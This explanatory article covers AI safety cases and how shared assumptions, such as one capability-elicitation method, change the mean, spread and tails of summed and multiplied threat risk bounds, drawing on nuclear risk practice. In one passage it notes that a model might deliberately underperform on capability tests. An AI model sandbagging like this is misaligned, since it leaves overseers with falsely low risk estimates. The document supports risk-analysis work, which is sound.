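# Shared assumptions and correlated uncertainty in AI safety case risk totals

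## What does it mean for several threat bounds to rest on one assumption?

In a safety case, a company sets out its reasoning and evidence for the claim that something it has built is safe enough to use under stated conditions. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers have long written them, and a few AI developers have started to do so for their most capable models. Someone might use such a model to build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or the model might sabotage the work its developer gives it. A developer can put an upper bound on the probability of each threat, then add the bounds to check whether the total is tolerable.

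The threat bounds being added together may not be separate findings. If one team used the same method to measure the model's abilities for every threat, and that method missed something, then every bound is too low. A shared assumption is a claim that must be true for two or more of the bounds to hold.

### What a safety case contains

Formal safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries adopted them later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that energy and transport companies used to show that their designs followed prescribed rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt whether following rules led anyone to think through the safety of the whole system. In a safety case, the reviewer instead presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer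 has to give convincing reasons to think otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are what the developer has to show, such as a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. Arguments break that objective into smaller claims, and evidence supports those claims. Assumptions belong in the scope, which sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. In their example, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. Once that allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new safety case.

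Objectives can be qualitative or numerical. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, uses a qualitative threshold, on the ground that nobody could yet reliably evaluate quantitative ones for frontier AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a draft case about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, which claims that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is less than 1 in 10,000. The draft sets out the controls and evidence that the company would need before anyone could defend that figure, but does not establish the figure itself.

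The 2024 template also shows the usual structure, in which the safety case for a whole AI system divides into smaller cases, one for each domain of risk. Each smaller case is a threat argument, which bounds the risk from one threat. A threat argument can have several evidence lines, which are separate bodies of evidence for the same claim, such as a set of automated tests and a trial with human experts.

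### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step framework for building an AI safety case. The developer describes the system and the decision at hand, then breaks the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out. Next, the developer sets out assumptions about the deployment setting, for example that no outsider can steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The developer then splits the system into subsystems, assesses the risk from each acting alone, and finally assesses the risk from several acting together. Because the assumptions about the deployment setting come before the detailed work on any single outcome, a mistake in them can affect all of that work.

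For the detailed work Clymer and colleagues distinguish four types of argument:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the model could not cause it given the monitoring and restrictions around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause it but would not, because it behaves as intended across a wide range of circumstances.
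- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the model to be safe.

They expected developers to rely on these roughly in that order as models grew stronger. A single safety case can mix them, for example by using an inability argument for biological weapons and a control argument for sabotage. Mixing the types does not by itself make the threat arguments independent. Inability and control arguments both need good capability elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Control arguments need it because testers have to find out whether the model could get past the safeguards if it tried its best.

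Clymer and colleagues define a safety case in terms of probability: the developer estimates that the chance of a catastrophe during the deployment window is below an acceptable threshold. They give 0.1% as an example of such a threshold and recommend lower ones for worse outcomes. Developers may also, if they wish, put a probability on every claim in the argument and combine them in a Bayesian network, a graph that records how the probability of one claim depends on others. For two claims that must both hold, the rule is

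P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B).

The first factor is the probability of A given that B is true. It equals the unconditional probability of A only if learning that B is true would not change the developer's estimate of A. When both claims require the same elicitation method to have worked, it usually would. The framework can therefore represent dependence between claims, but someone still has to estimate the conditional probabilities.

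### Risk budgets and conditional bounds

A risk budget is the total tolerable probability of catastrophe, divided among threats. The metaphor comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which treats a quantitative risk tolerance as a sum that developers may "spend". A company that wants to improve its model's coding ability might assign a larger share to cyber misuse and leave less for other threats. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the total, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. When they wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set a quantitative risk tolerance.

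In 2026, companies were still some way from using a summed risk budget. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers' safety frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and often omit the overall judgement or leave it implicit. They also doubt that the harms fit on one scale, since economic damage, loss of life and violations of rights differ in kind. A budget stated as a probability of catastrophe avoids part of that difficulty by counting only catastrophes and treating them as interchangeable. That is a considerable simplification, but the risks can't be added into a total without something like it.

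The entries in such a budget are often conditional bounds, which are risk figures that are valid only if a stated assumption is true. An example is "at most 0.1%, provided that the elicitation method works". If the method does not work, the bound no longer applies, and the risk could be 0.2% or 20%. It is easy to drop the condition when copying the figure from a technical annex into a sum.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to separate a claim from confidence in the claim. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow. Such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, so the forecaster can state 95% confidence in this one. The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasoning behind it. Similarly, a developer could claim that a risk is at most 0.1% and have 97% confidence in the argument for that claim.

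These two numbers do not yet give an overall risk. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a system is safe as some function of both, without specifying the function. What is missing is the risk in the remaining 3% of cases, where the argument fails. With that third number the calculation is ordinary probability:

overall risk = (chance the assumption holds × risk if it holds) + (chance it fails × risk if it fails).

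### Chance and lack of knowledge

The 3% is a different kind of probability from the chance that a terrorist plot succeeds. Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in how events turn out, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how things are. Lecture slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrate both with a safety relief valve. The number of times the valve operates before it fails is random. Its true failure rate is fixed, but the analyst does not know it exactly. More testing improves the estimate of the rate, but the variability remains, as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) points out.

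*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise, so the boundary depends partly on the analyst. By this definition, doubt about an elicitation method is epistemic, because a stronger attempt at elicitation might settle it. Whether the method brought out what this particular model can do was fixed when the testing ended. A 3% chance of failure therefore expresses how strongly the developer doubts a fact that is the same every day and may be the same for every threat. It does not mean that the method fails on three days in every hundred.

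The NRC's glossary of risk terms divides epistemic uncertainty into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a number in an accepted model, such as a failure rate. Model uncertainty arises where experts have no agreed approach and the choice affects the result. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the analysis leaves out and, according to the glossary, cannot be quantified. Doubt about elicitation is mostly model uncertainty. It is also partly completeness uncertainty, because testers cannot list every technique that someone may later discover. Any exact figure for this doubt, including 3%, is a judgement.

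### Three meanings of "correlated"

People who call AI risks correlated may have any of three situations in mind, and each calls for a different analysis.

One catastrophe may make another more likely. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack disables a country's hospitals and disease surveillance. An engineered pathogen that doctors would otherwise have contained then spreads.

Alternatively, one outside event may cause both threats. Thieves who steal a model's weights can run it without safeguards, which makes both biological and cyber misuse more likely, even if neither leads to the other. Nuclear engineers call a closely related problem common-cause failure, which the NRC defines as the failure of two or more components from a shared cause, such as a common manufacturer or the same faulty maintenance. Clymer and colleagues discuss an AI version, the infectious jailbreak, which is an input that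 makes one AI system break its rules and pass the same input on to others.

The remaining possibility is that both estimates rest on the same mistaken belief. Suppose testers prompt a model poorly and wrongly conclude that it can neither help design a pathogen nor find serious flaws in software. This mistake connects the two estimates even though no disaster has set off another and no theft or jailbreak has occurred. The NRC calls this state-of-knowledge correlation, a dependence that arises when analysts use the same data to quantify the probabilities of two or more events. The term can be extended to estimates that share a method or an expert's judgement.

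Unlike the links in the other two cases, the link through the mistaken belief depends on the developer's uncertainty about whether the elicitation method worked. While that uncertainty lasts, a biological catastrophe is evidence that the testers missed something, so it should raise the estimate for cyber misuse as well. If the developer learned for certain whether the method worked, a catastrophe would no longer raise the cyber estimate for this reason. A weight theft would still endanger both threat arguments, and a cyberattack could still cripple the response to a pandemic.

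In practice, a mistaken assumption can also help to cause the harm, because a developer who wrongly believes that a model is weak will probably leave off safeguards. This makes little difference to the arithmetic, provided that the risk figure for the case where the assumption fails accounts for the missing safeguards. Shared assumptions create dependence through mistaken belief, while triggering and common causes need models of how events unfold, such as the event trees and fault trees that nuclear engineers draw.

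### A running example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and has a risk budget of 1% for the deployment window. The budget covers four threats: biological misuse, cyber misuse, automated AI research (the model speeds up AI development beyond what people can oversee) and sabotage by the model. An even split allows 0.25% for each.

All four threat arguments depend on the same elicitation method. If the method works, each threat carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If it does not, the model is more capable than the tests showed and each threat carries a 5% risk. The developer puts the chance that the method does not work at 3%. For each threat, then:

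0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 5% = 0.097% + 0.150% = 0.247%.

Four times 0.247% is 0.988%, just under the budget. This is the expected total, meaning the sum of the threat probabilities averaged over everything uncertain, which here is whether the method works.

The numbers are not based on measurements, and the 0.1% is a conditional bound on one threat, unrelated to the threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration. The example also simplifies in two ways. First, it assumes that the elicitation method either works for all four threats or fails for all four, whereas a real method could bring out a model's skill at hacking and miss its skill at biology. Second, it assumes that once we know whether the method works, a catastrophe of one kind makes the others neither more nor less likely. This rules out one catastrophe triggering another, as well as other common causes, so the shared assumption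 is the only link between the four threats.

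## Does a shared assumption raise the total risk or only spread it differently?

Sharing an assumption does not change the expected total risk, which a developer compares with its risk budget. The common claim that treating errors from one source as independent understates the total risk is therefore false for the expected total. Sharing an assumption does change the spread. The total will usually be low and occasionally very high, whereas separate assumptions would give moderate overshoots more often.

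*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim that is easy to read this way. Its risk models use capability test results as inputs. If testers fail to elicit an AI model's full capabilities, through lack of effort or because the model deliberately underperforms, Murray and colleagues expect "a massive common cause of underestimation" across all the risk models at once. They are right, but the underestimation comes from leaving the chance of failure out of each estimate. In the running example, leaving it out gives a total of 0.4% instead of 0.988%, and would do so even if the four threats had nothing in common. The comparison below includes the 3% doubt in every bound, so only the sharing varies.

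### One assumption or four

Suppose a second developer has the same four threats and the same numbers, but each threat argument rests on its own assumption. Each assumption has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others. The risk from each threat is still 0.1% if its assumption holds, 5% if it fails, and 0.247% overall.

The true total is the sum of the four threat probabilities as someone would calculate it who knew which assumptions hold. Each bound that fails adds 5% − 0.1% = 4.9 percentage points, so if k bounds fail,

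true total = 0.4% + k × 4.9%.

With one shared assumption, k is either 0 or 4. With four separate ones it can be anything in between, and the binomial formula gives the probabilities:

P(k bounds fail) = (number of ways to choose k of 4) × 0.03^k × 0.97^(4−k).

| Bounds that fail | True total | Probability, one shared assumption | Probability, four separate assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 97% | 88.53% |
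| 1 | 5.3% | 0 | 10.95% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 0 | 0.51% |
| 3 | 15.1% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 3% | 0.00008% |

### What does not rise

With a shared assumption, the expected total is the 0.988% of the running example. With separate assumptions, the average number of failed bounds is 4 × 0.03 = 0.12, so the expected total is

0.4% + 0.12 × 4.9% = 0.4% + 0.588% = 0.988%.

The two agree because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on each other. You can therefore find the expected total by averaging each threat separately and adding the results, without knowing which failures happen together.

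Nuclear engineers rely on the same rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (TECDOC-1983, 2021) explains how to combine the risks to a reactor from fires, floods, earthquakes and internal faults. It notes that mean frequencies add, however uncertain the inputs are and however strongly the uncertainties depend on each other. The rule also covers proposals for AI thresholds such as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which calculates the extra harm that AI adds along each route of attack, then sums over the routes. An error common to several routes would not bias that sum, as long as each route's expected harm already allowed for it.

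The chance of at least one catastrophe actually falls a little. If the shared assumption holds, this chance is 1 − 0.999⁴ = 0.399%, and if it fails, 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.55%. Weighting the two gives

0.97 × 0.399% + 0.03 × 18.55% = 0.944%.

With separate assumptions, each threat has an independent 0.247% chance, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99753⁴ = 0.984%. Sharing an assumption lowers this total because it makes catastrophes more likely to coincide, and a deployment with two catastrophes counts only once. However the threats depend on each other, the total cannot exceed the sum of the four probabilities, 0.988%, or fall below the 0.247% for a single threat. A developer can therefore add the four probabilities to get a valid upper limit on the chance of any catastrophe without knowing how the threats are related.

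Sharing also makes it less likely that the true total exceeds the 1% budget. A single failed bound is enough to take the total to 5.3%. The probability that at least one bound fails is 3% if all four share an assumption, and 1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5% if each depends on a separate one.

The same pattern arises in statistics when many research teams test hypotheses on one dataset, since an unlucky sample can mislead all of them. In *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error*, Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2026) worked out how this affects false positives, which are effects that appear in the data by chance. If C tests each have a probability α of a false positive, the expected number of false positives is Cα, however much data the tests share. The chance of at least one is lowest when either all the tests give false positives or none do. With twenty tests at the 5% level, the expected number is always one,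 but the chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent and 5% if they are perfectly dependent.

Dale and colleagues conclude that the chance of at least one error is the wrong criterion for managing research on a large scale, because minimising it favours designs that concentrate errors. This objection is weaker for AI catastrophes. Twenty false findings are much worse than one, but if a single catastrophe would destroy everything the developer is trying to protect, the chance of at least one is the right thing to minimise.

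### What does rise

The true total can exceed 10% only if at least two bounds fail. The probability of that is 3% if the bounds share an assumption and 0.52% if their assumptions are separate. The gap is far wider for all four bounds failing, which has a probability of 3% with a shared assumption and 0.03⁴, or about 0.00008%, with separate ones.

The same reversal occurs in reliability engineering. A series system fails when any part fails, while a parallel system fails only when every part does. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (2025) shows that for two-part systems, wrongly assuming independence produces errors of opposite sign in the two survival probabilities. When the parts tend to fail together, the assumption underestimates the series system's chance of survival and overestimates the parallel system's.

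The standard deviation, a measure of how far the true total typically lies from its average, doubles. For a single threat it is

4.9% × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.836%.

When the failures are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so four threats have a standard deviation of √4 × 0.836% = 1.67%. When the failures coincide, the standard deviations add, giving 4 × 0.836% = 3.34%. The ratio of the second standard deviation to the first is the square root of the number of threats, which is 2 for four threats and 3 for nine.

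A shared assumption can raise or lower a percentile of the total. The 95th percentile is the smallest value that the true total stays at or below with at least 95% probability. With a shared assumption, the total is 0.4% with 97% probability, so the 95th percentile is 0.4%. With separate assumptions, the total is 0.4% with only 88.5% probability, so the 95th percentile is the next possible value, 5.3%. The order reverses at the 99th percentile, which is 20% with a shared assumption, because 97% is less than the required 99%, and still 5.3% with separate assumptions.

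So a regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the true total was below 1% would approve the developer with the shared assumption and reject the other. A regulator who wanted 99% confidence that the total was below 10% would do the opposite.

### Between fully shared and fully separate

Real threat arguments will probably share some weaknesses and not others. Suppose each bound still has a 3% chance of failing, but one percentage point of this comes from a flaw common to all four and the rest from flaws specific to each. The expected total is again 0.988%, and the standard deviation is 2.35%, about midway between the two extremes. But the chance that all four bounds fail is just over 1%, more than ten thousand times the chance with separate assumptions. Almost all of that probability comes from the common flaw.

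*Asymptotic Behaviour of Unexpected Losses*, a 2026 paper on pooled losses, cites a similar result from the mathematics of insurance and finance.

According to the paper, if nobody can rule out even slight positive dependence, the largest losses may behave as though they were perfectly dependent. Anyone who relies on pooling to reduce those losses may then underestimate the risk.

More sharing can make the total less likely to exceed a given threshold. Suppose the developer uses one elicitation method for biological and cyber misuse and an unrelated one for automated AI research and sabotage, each with a 3% chance of failing. If either fails, two bounds fail and the true total is at least 10.2%. The chance of exceeding 10% is then 1 − 0.97² = 5.9%, nearly twice the 3% chance with a single method for all four. But the chance of reaching 20% drops from 3% to 0.03² = 0.09%.

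The average overshoot ranks these cases more consistently. It is the amount by which the true total exceeds some threshold, counted as zero when it does not, and averaged over all the possibilities. Insurers call this the stop-loss premium. For a threshold of 1%, the shared case gives 0.03 × 19 = 0.57 percentage points. The separate case gives

0.1095 × 4.3 + 0.0051 × 9.2 + 0.0001 × 14.1 = 0.52 percentage points,

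where the failure of all four bounds is too unlikely to matter. The shared case exceeds the budget less often, but by so much that its average overshoot is larger. For a threshold of 10% the figures are 0.30 and 0.0016 percentage points. With two methods for two threats each, the overshoot falls between the shared and separate figures at both thresholds.

*Data Gluttony* (2025), a paper on false positives in large datasets, uses stop-loss premiums to compare sets of studies. Comparing the premiums at every threshold shows whether all risk-averse people would prefer one set to another. By this test, a risk-averse developer should prefer four separate assumptions to one shared assumption, even though the expected total is the same and the separate assumptions make it more likely that the total exceeds the budget.

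### Mistakes that do understate the risk

The claim about independence probably survives because several related mistakes really do make a total look safer than it is. One concerns safety margins. Scientists often combine measurement uncertainties by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. *Combined Standard Uncertainty*, a guide to the standard method, gives this formula for measurements that are uncorrelated. For a sum of two quantities with uncertainties u₁ and u₂ and correlation r, the full formula is

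u² = u₁² + u₂² + 2 × r × u₁ × u₂.

If r is 0, the last term is zero and the root-sum-of-squares rule is correct. If r is 1, the uncertainties add. Suppose a developer reports the expected total plus two standard deviations as a cautious figure. Root-sum-of-squares gives 0.988% + 2 × 1.67% = 4.3%. If all four bounds share one assumption, the correct figure is 0.988% + 2 × 3.34% = 7.7%. The shared assumption doesn't change the expected total, but root-sum-of-squares gives only half the correct margin above it.

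Climate scientists have the same problem when they project sea levels by adding the contributions of melting glaciers, ice sheets and warming water. *Uncertainty in sea level rise projections due to the dependence between contributors* (Le Bars, 2018) explains that the uncertainty of the total depends on how the contributors' uncertainties correlate. An engineer designing a sea wall for a high-end projection needs to know that correlation.

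A second mistake is to expect errors to average out when threats share an assumption. The standard deviation for one threat is 3.4 times its expected risk. If each threat rests on a separate assumption, errors partly average out, and the ratio falls to 1.7 for the sum of four threats and 0.85 for sixteen. If the threats share an assumption, the ratio stays at 3.4 however many the developer adds. Splitting "cyber misuse" into ten narrower scenarios may improve the analysis in other ways, but it doesn't reduce the relative uncertainty from an assumption that all ten share.

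As one precaution against this, Murray and colleagues draw all the inputs for each simulation run from a single expert when they combine several experts' estimates. An expert who is too optimistic about one step in an attack may well be too optimistic about the next, and drawing each input from a different expert would make such biases seem to cancel. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out some dependencies, such as that more attackers will probably try if success becomes more likely. Ziosi and colleagues consider capturing such interdependencies one of the central challenges of AI risk modelling, which they call a nascent field.

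The remaining mistake is to treat two catastrophes as exactly twice as bad as one. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *compound existential risk* describes events that might destroy humanity's prospects only in combination. A country that could recover from a pandemic, or from the loss of its power grid, might not recover from both. Sharing an assumption makes such combinations more likely. If the elicitation method has failed, the chance of two or more catastrophes is

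1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ = 1.40%.

Multiplying by 3% and adding a small amount for the case where the method works gives 0.043%. With separate assumptions, the figure is 0.0036%, about a twelfth as much.

How much this matters depends on how harmful the combination is. Suppose one catastrophe does one unit of harm and two or more together do ten. Expected harm is then 0.0133 units with a shared assumption and 0.0102 with separate ones, a difference of about 30%. If two or more do a hundred units of harm, the figures are 0.052 and 0.013, so sharing makes the expected harm almost four times as large. The common claim can therefore be true of expected harm under a particular view of how harms combine, but the expected number of catastrophes is the same in both cases.

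### Which statistic suits which decision

| Statistic | One shared assumption | Four separate assumptions | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 0.988% | 0.988% | Does the deployment fit the risk budget? |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 0.944% | 0.984% | How likely is any catastrophe at all? |
| Chance that the true total exceeds 1% | 3% | 11.5% | How likely is it that the budget is really being exceeded? |
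| Chance that the true total exceeds 10% | 3% | 0.52% | How likely is it that the deployment is grossly unsafe? |
| Chance that all four bounds fail | 3% | 0.00008% | Could the whole safety case collapse at once? |
| Standard deviation of the true total | 3.34% | 1.67% | How wide should the margin be? |
| 95th percentile of the true total | 0.4% | 5.3% | What total can we be 95% sure of not exceeding? |
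| 99th percentile of the true total | 20% | 5.3% | What total can we be 99% sure of not exceeding? |
| Chance of two or more catastrophes | 0.043% | 0.0036% | How likely are harms that compound each other? |

The expected total is the natural choice for dividing a budget among threats, because it is the only statistic in the table that a developer can always find by adding up separate figures for each threat. The IAEA gives further reasons for using the mean in decisions. The mean is a single number that people can compare with a simple limit, and it reflects the whole distribution, including the extreme values that a median ignores. However, the mean may not match any total that could actually occur. In the shared case, the true total is either 0.4% or 20%, but the expected total is 0.988%.

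Some legal definitions suggest a different statistic. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or by more than a billion dollars in damage. They add that SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, not the total over a year. A regulator putting a probability on that definition would most naturally ask for the chance of at least one such incident. For small risks, this chance is so close to the expected total that the choice hardly matters (for example, 0.944% compared with 0.988%).

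The choice matters much more for a government that could cope with one disaster but not with several. Such a government could use a limit line, which sets a lower permitted frequency for accidents with worse consequences. The IAEA traces the idea to Farmer's 1967 proposal for choosing reactor sites, which related the size of a radioactive iodine release to the number of years between such releases. An AI version might allow a 1% chance of one catastrophe but only a 0.01% chance of two or more. The developer with separate assumptions would meet both limits, while the developer with the shared assumption would exceed the second by a factor of four, even though their expected totals are the same.

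Percentiles need more care than the other measures when the doubt is about a yes-or-no question. If the developer's doubt about the shared elicitation method were 6% instead of 3%, the expected total would rise from 0.988% to 1.576%, but the 95th percentile would jump from 0.4% to 20%. The 3% is a judgement, not a measurement, so a decision that depends on which side of that jump the percentile falls is fragile. Reporting the possible totals with their probabilities is safer, and takes only two lines in the shared case.

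### Adding estimates of unequal quality

So far all four threats have had equally good estimates. In practice, a developer may have extensive trials for cyber misuse and little more than expert opinion for sabotage. Reactor operators have a similar problem, which most of the IAEA document deals with. Their analysts may model internal faults in detail and cover rarer hazards with a bounding estimate, a deliberately pessimistic figure that avoids a full analysis.

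The IAEA generally accepts adding a mean to a bounding estimate, as long as the analyst understands and documents what the result represents. The sum is no longer an expected total. If the developer in the running example replaces the 0.247% for sabotage with a cautious 0.8%, the sum rises from 0.988% to 1.541% and exceeds the budget, although nothing about the model has changed.

A pessimistic estimate for one threat can also make people complacent about the others. Halving the biological risk would cut the original total by 12.5% but the inflated total by only 8%, so the same safeguard looks less worthwhile. The IAEA warns of this effect in reactor studies, where an overly conservative estimate for one hazard can make contributors with more realistic estimates look unimportant. It considers this a problem especially for new reactor designs, whose core damage frequency may be around one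 in ten million per year. Earthquakes can dominate both the average and the uncertainty for these designs, and readers can then learn almost nothing about the other hazards from the total.

A large, well-understood risk can also obscure a small, poorly understood one. Adding a frequency of one in ten million per year to one of one in ten thousand changes the sum by a tenth of a percent, so even a very wide uncertainty in the smaller figure barely affects the total. This is harmless only if the smaller figure really is small. The Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American report that established the method, analyzed fires and external events in a simplified way and mostly concluded that they contributed little. Later studies found that external events might contribute more.

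Overlaps between entries cause a different error, double counting. The IAEA gives the example of separate models for high wind, extreme rain and both at once. To avoid counting storms twice, the frequency in the wind model has to exclude storms that also bring extreme rain, and the frequency in the rain model has to exclude storms that also bring high wind. Similarly, an AI developer who adds a line to a risk budget for a combined biological and cyber attack would have to remove that attack from the existing biological and cyber lines.

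When analysts build a separate model for each hazard and add the resulting distributions, they lose track of components that appear in several models. The IAEA describes the resulting imprecision in the uncertainty as usually not serious. This may not hold for AI safety cases. A reactor model contains many components, and the failure rate of any one pump may account for little of the total. In the running example, one assumption accounts for most of the total, and losing track of the fact that it is shared halves the standard deviation and cuts the 99th percentile from 20% to 5.3%.

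The document measures how much of the total risk depends on a common component. For each hazard, the analyst estimates the fraction of the risk that involves the component, then weights that fraction by the hazard's share of the total. If a component accounts for 10% of the earthquake risk and 40% of the risk from internal faults, and earthquakes make up 80% of the total, its overall share is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. A developer can treat an assumption the same way. Doubt about elicitation adds 0.147 percentage points to each threat's 0.1%, so it accounts for about 60% of each threat's expected risk and of the expected total. If the threats share one assumption, a single study confirming the elicitation method would remove that 60% and lower the expected total from 0.988% to 0.4%, whereas with four separate assumptions the developer would have to settle four questions to get the same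 reduction.

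## What changes when probabilities are multiplied instead of added?

Shared assumptions don't change the expected total because it is a sum, but the risk from a single threat is often a product. For biological misuse, someone has to make a serious attempt, the safeguards have to miss it, and mass harm has to follow, so an analyst multiplies the probabilities of these steps. Anthropic's two-part risk estimate is also a product. When the factors in a product depend on the same uncertain assumption, the expected risk is usually higher than if they were independent.

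Suppose the developer in the running example has two safeguards against biological misuse: a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and a monitor that searches past conversations for anything the filter let through. The developer puts the chance of a serious attempt at 50%, and the chance that an attempt which beats both safeguards ends in catastrophe at 20%. Each safeguard has a 3% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%, and

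risk = 0.5 × 0.0009 × 0.2 = 0.009%.

Now suppose both safeguards rest on one assumption, for instance that testers found every important way to disguise a dangerous request. The assumption has a 3% chance of being false, and both safeguards fail whenever it is. Then

risk = 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.3%.

That is 33 times higher and exceeds the 0.25% budgeted for this threat. The monitor adds no protection because it fails in the same cases as the filter. Layered alignment techniques may have the same problem if their weaknesses overlap.

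Four threats like this one would have an expected total of 1.2%, but the calculation that assumes independence gives 0.036%. Adding the four figures is correct whatever the threats have in common. The error comes from multiplying probabilities as if they were independent when calculating each figure.

### Where the extra risk comes from

For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

average of X × Y = (average of X × average of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

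The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. It is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. The average of a sum has no covariance term.

Safeguards rarely fail outright. More plausibly, each one misses 1% of attempts if the shared assumption is true and 50% if it is false. With a 3% chance that it is false, the average miss rate is 0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 50% = 2.47%, and squaring that gives 0.061%. But if misses are independent once we know whether the assumption holds, the chance that both safeguards miss an attempt is

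0.97 × 0.01² + 0.03 × 0.5² = 0.010% + 0.750% = 0.760%,

about twelve times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case where the assumption is false. The gap between 0.061% and 0.760% is the covariance, which here equals the variance of the miss rate, 0.03 × 0.97 × 0.49² = 0.699%.

A shared assumption can also lower the expected product. Analysts may be unsure what counts as a serious attempt, and a looser definition gives more attempts but a smaller share that succeed. The covariance is then negative, and multiplying the averages overstates the risk. Uncertainty about a model's capabilities mostly has the opposite effect, because a model that is stronger than the tests showed probably attracts more attempts and also makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

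### Components that share their data

Apostolakis and Kaplan described this problem for nuclear reactors in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). Reactor operators use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to calculate the frequency of accidents from the failure probabilities of individual parts. NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on handling uncertainty in these calculations, draws on the 1981 paper. As of August 2026, the NRC listed the 2017 version by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, as the latest revision.

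Their example has two motor-operated valves in parallel, so that the system fails only if both valves fail to open. Engineers estimate the failure probability X from pooled records of similar valves and don't know it exactly. Whatever X is, it is the same for both valves, so the system fails with probability X². The engineers need the average of X², and they can get it from the definition of variance. If m is the average of X, then

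variance = average of (X − m)² = average of X² − m²,

and therefore

average of X² = m² + variance.

With the data from the 1981 paper, the mean m is 0.0015 and the average of X² is 0.000006. Squaring the mean gives 0.00000225, which is too low by a factor of 2.7. The variance of the system's failure probability is also too low, by a factor of about fifty.

Neither valve's failure affects the other. If the engineers knew the failure probability X exactly, its variance would be zero, and squaring its mean would give the right probability that both valves fail. The error arises because both valves' estimates depend on the same uncertain X. This is called state-of-knowledge correlation, and it also links threat estimates that rest on the same mistaken belief.

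A simulation can account for this shared uncertainty by drawing one value of X on each run and using it for every component in the group. Separate draws would often pair a good valve with a bad one, even though both are equally good or bad in the engineers' model. Murray and colleagues apply the same principle when they take all the inputs for a run from one expert. In a model that multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an attack, drawing the inputs together changes the average result as well as the spread.

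Drouin and colleagues point out that ignoring correlation can make the spread too narrow even when the correlated parts belong to different combinations of failures. The average is wrong only when the parts have to fail together. For AI threats, this means that an assumption shared between biological and cyber misuse widens the spread of the total risk, while an assumption shared between two safeguards against the same threat also raises the total's average.

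The NRC guidance applies this method to parameter uncertainty, such as doubt about a failure rate. For model uncertainty, which covers most of the doubt about elicitation, it recommends sensitivity analysis, or rerunning the calculation with a different assumption to see how much the result changes. Averaging over doubt about elicitation uses the same mathematics as the valve calculation, but a developer has no pooled record of elicitation failures to estimate the variance from.

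### How quickly the error grows

Engineers often describe an uncertain failure probability with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. They state its width as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. With a median of 1 in 1,000 and an error factor of 10, the true value has a 5% chance of being above 1 in 100 and a 5% chance of being below 1 in 10,000.

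The standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645. If n components share the same estimate and all have to fail, the correct average exceeds the mean raised to the power n by a factor of

e^(n(n − 1)σ²/2).

For an error factor of 10, σ is 1.40. The multiplier is then e^1.96 = 7.1 for two components and e^5.88 = 357 for three.

| Error factor | Two components | Three components |
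|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.56 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 357 |

The largest multipliers depend heavily on the upper tail of the lognormal distribution. With a median of 1 in 1,000 and an error factor of 10, nearly a quarter of the three-component average comes from values of X above 1, which are impossible for a probability. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the average of X² cannot exceed m, the average of X, so the multiplier for two components is at most 1/m. For safeguards that each fail with probability 3%, that limit is 33, the figure in the fully shared example. The lognormal multipliers therefore suit rare failures of well-studied hardware better than AI safeguards that may fail several percent of the time.

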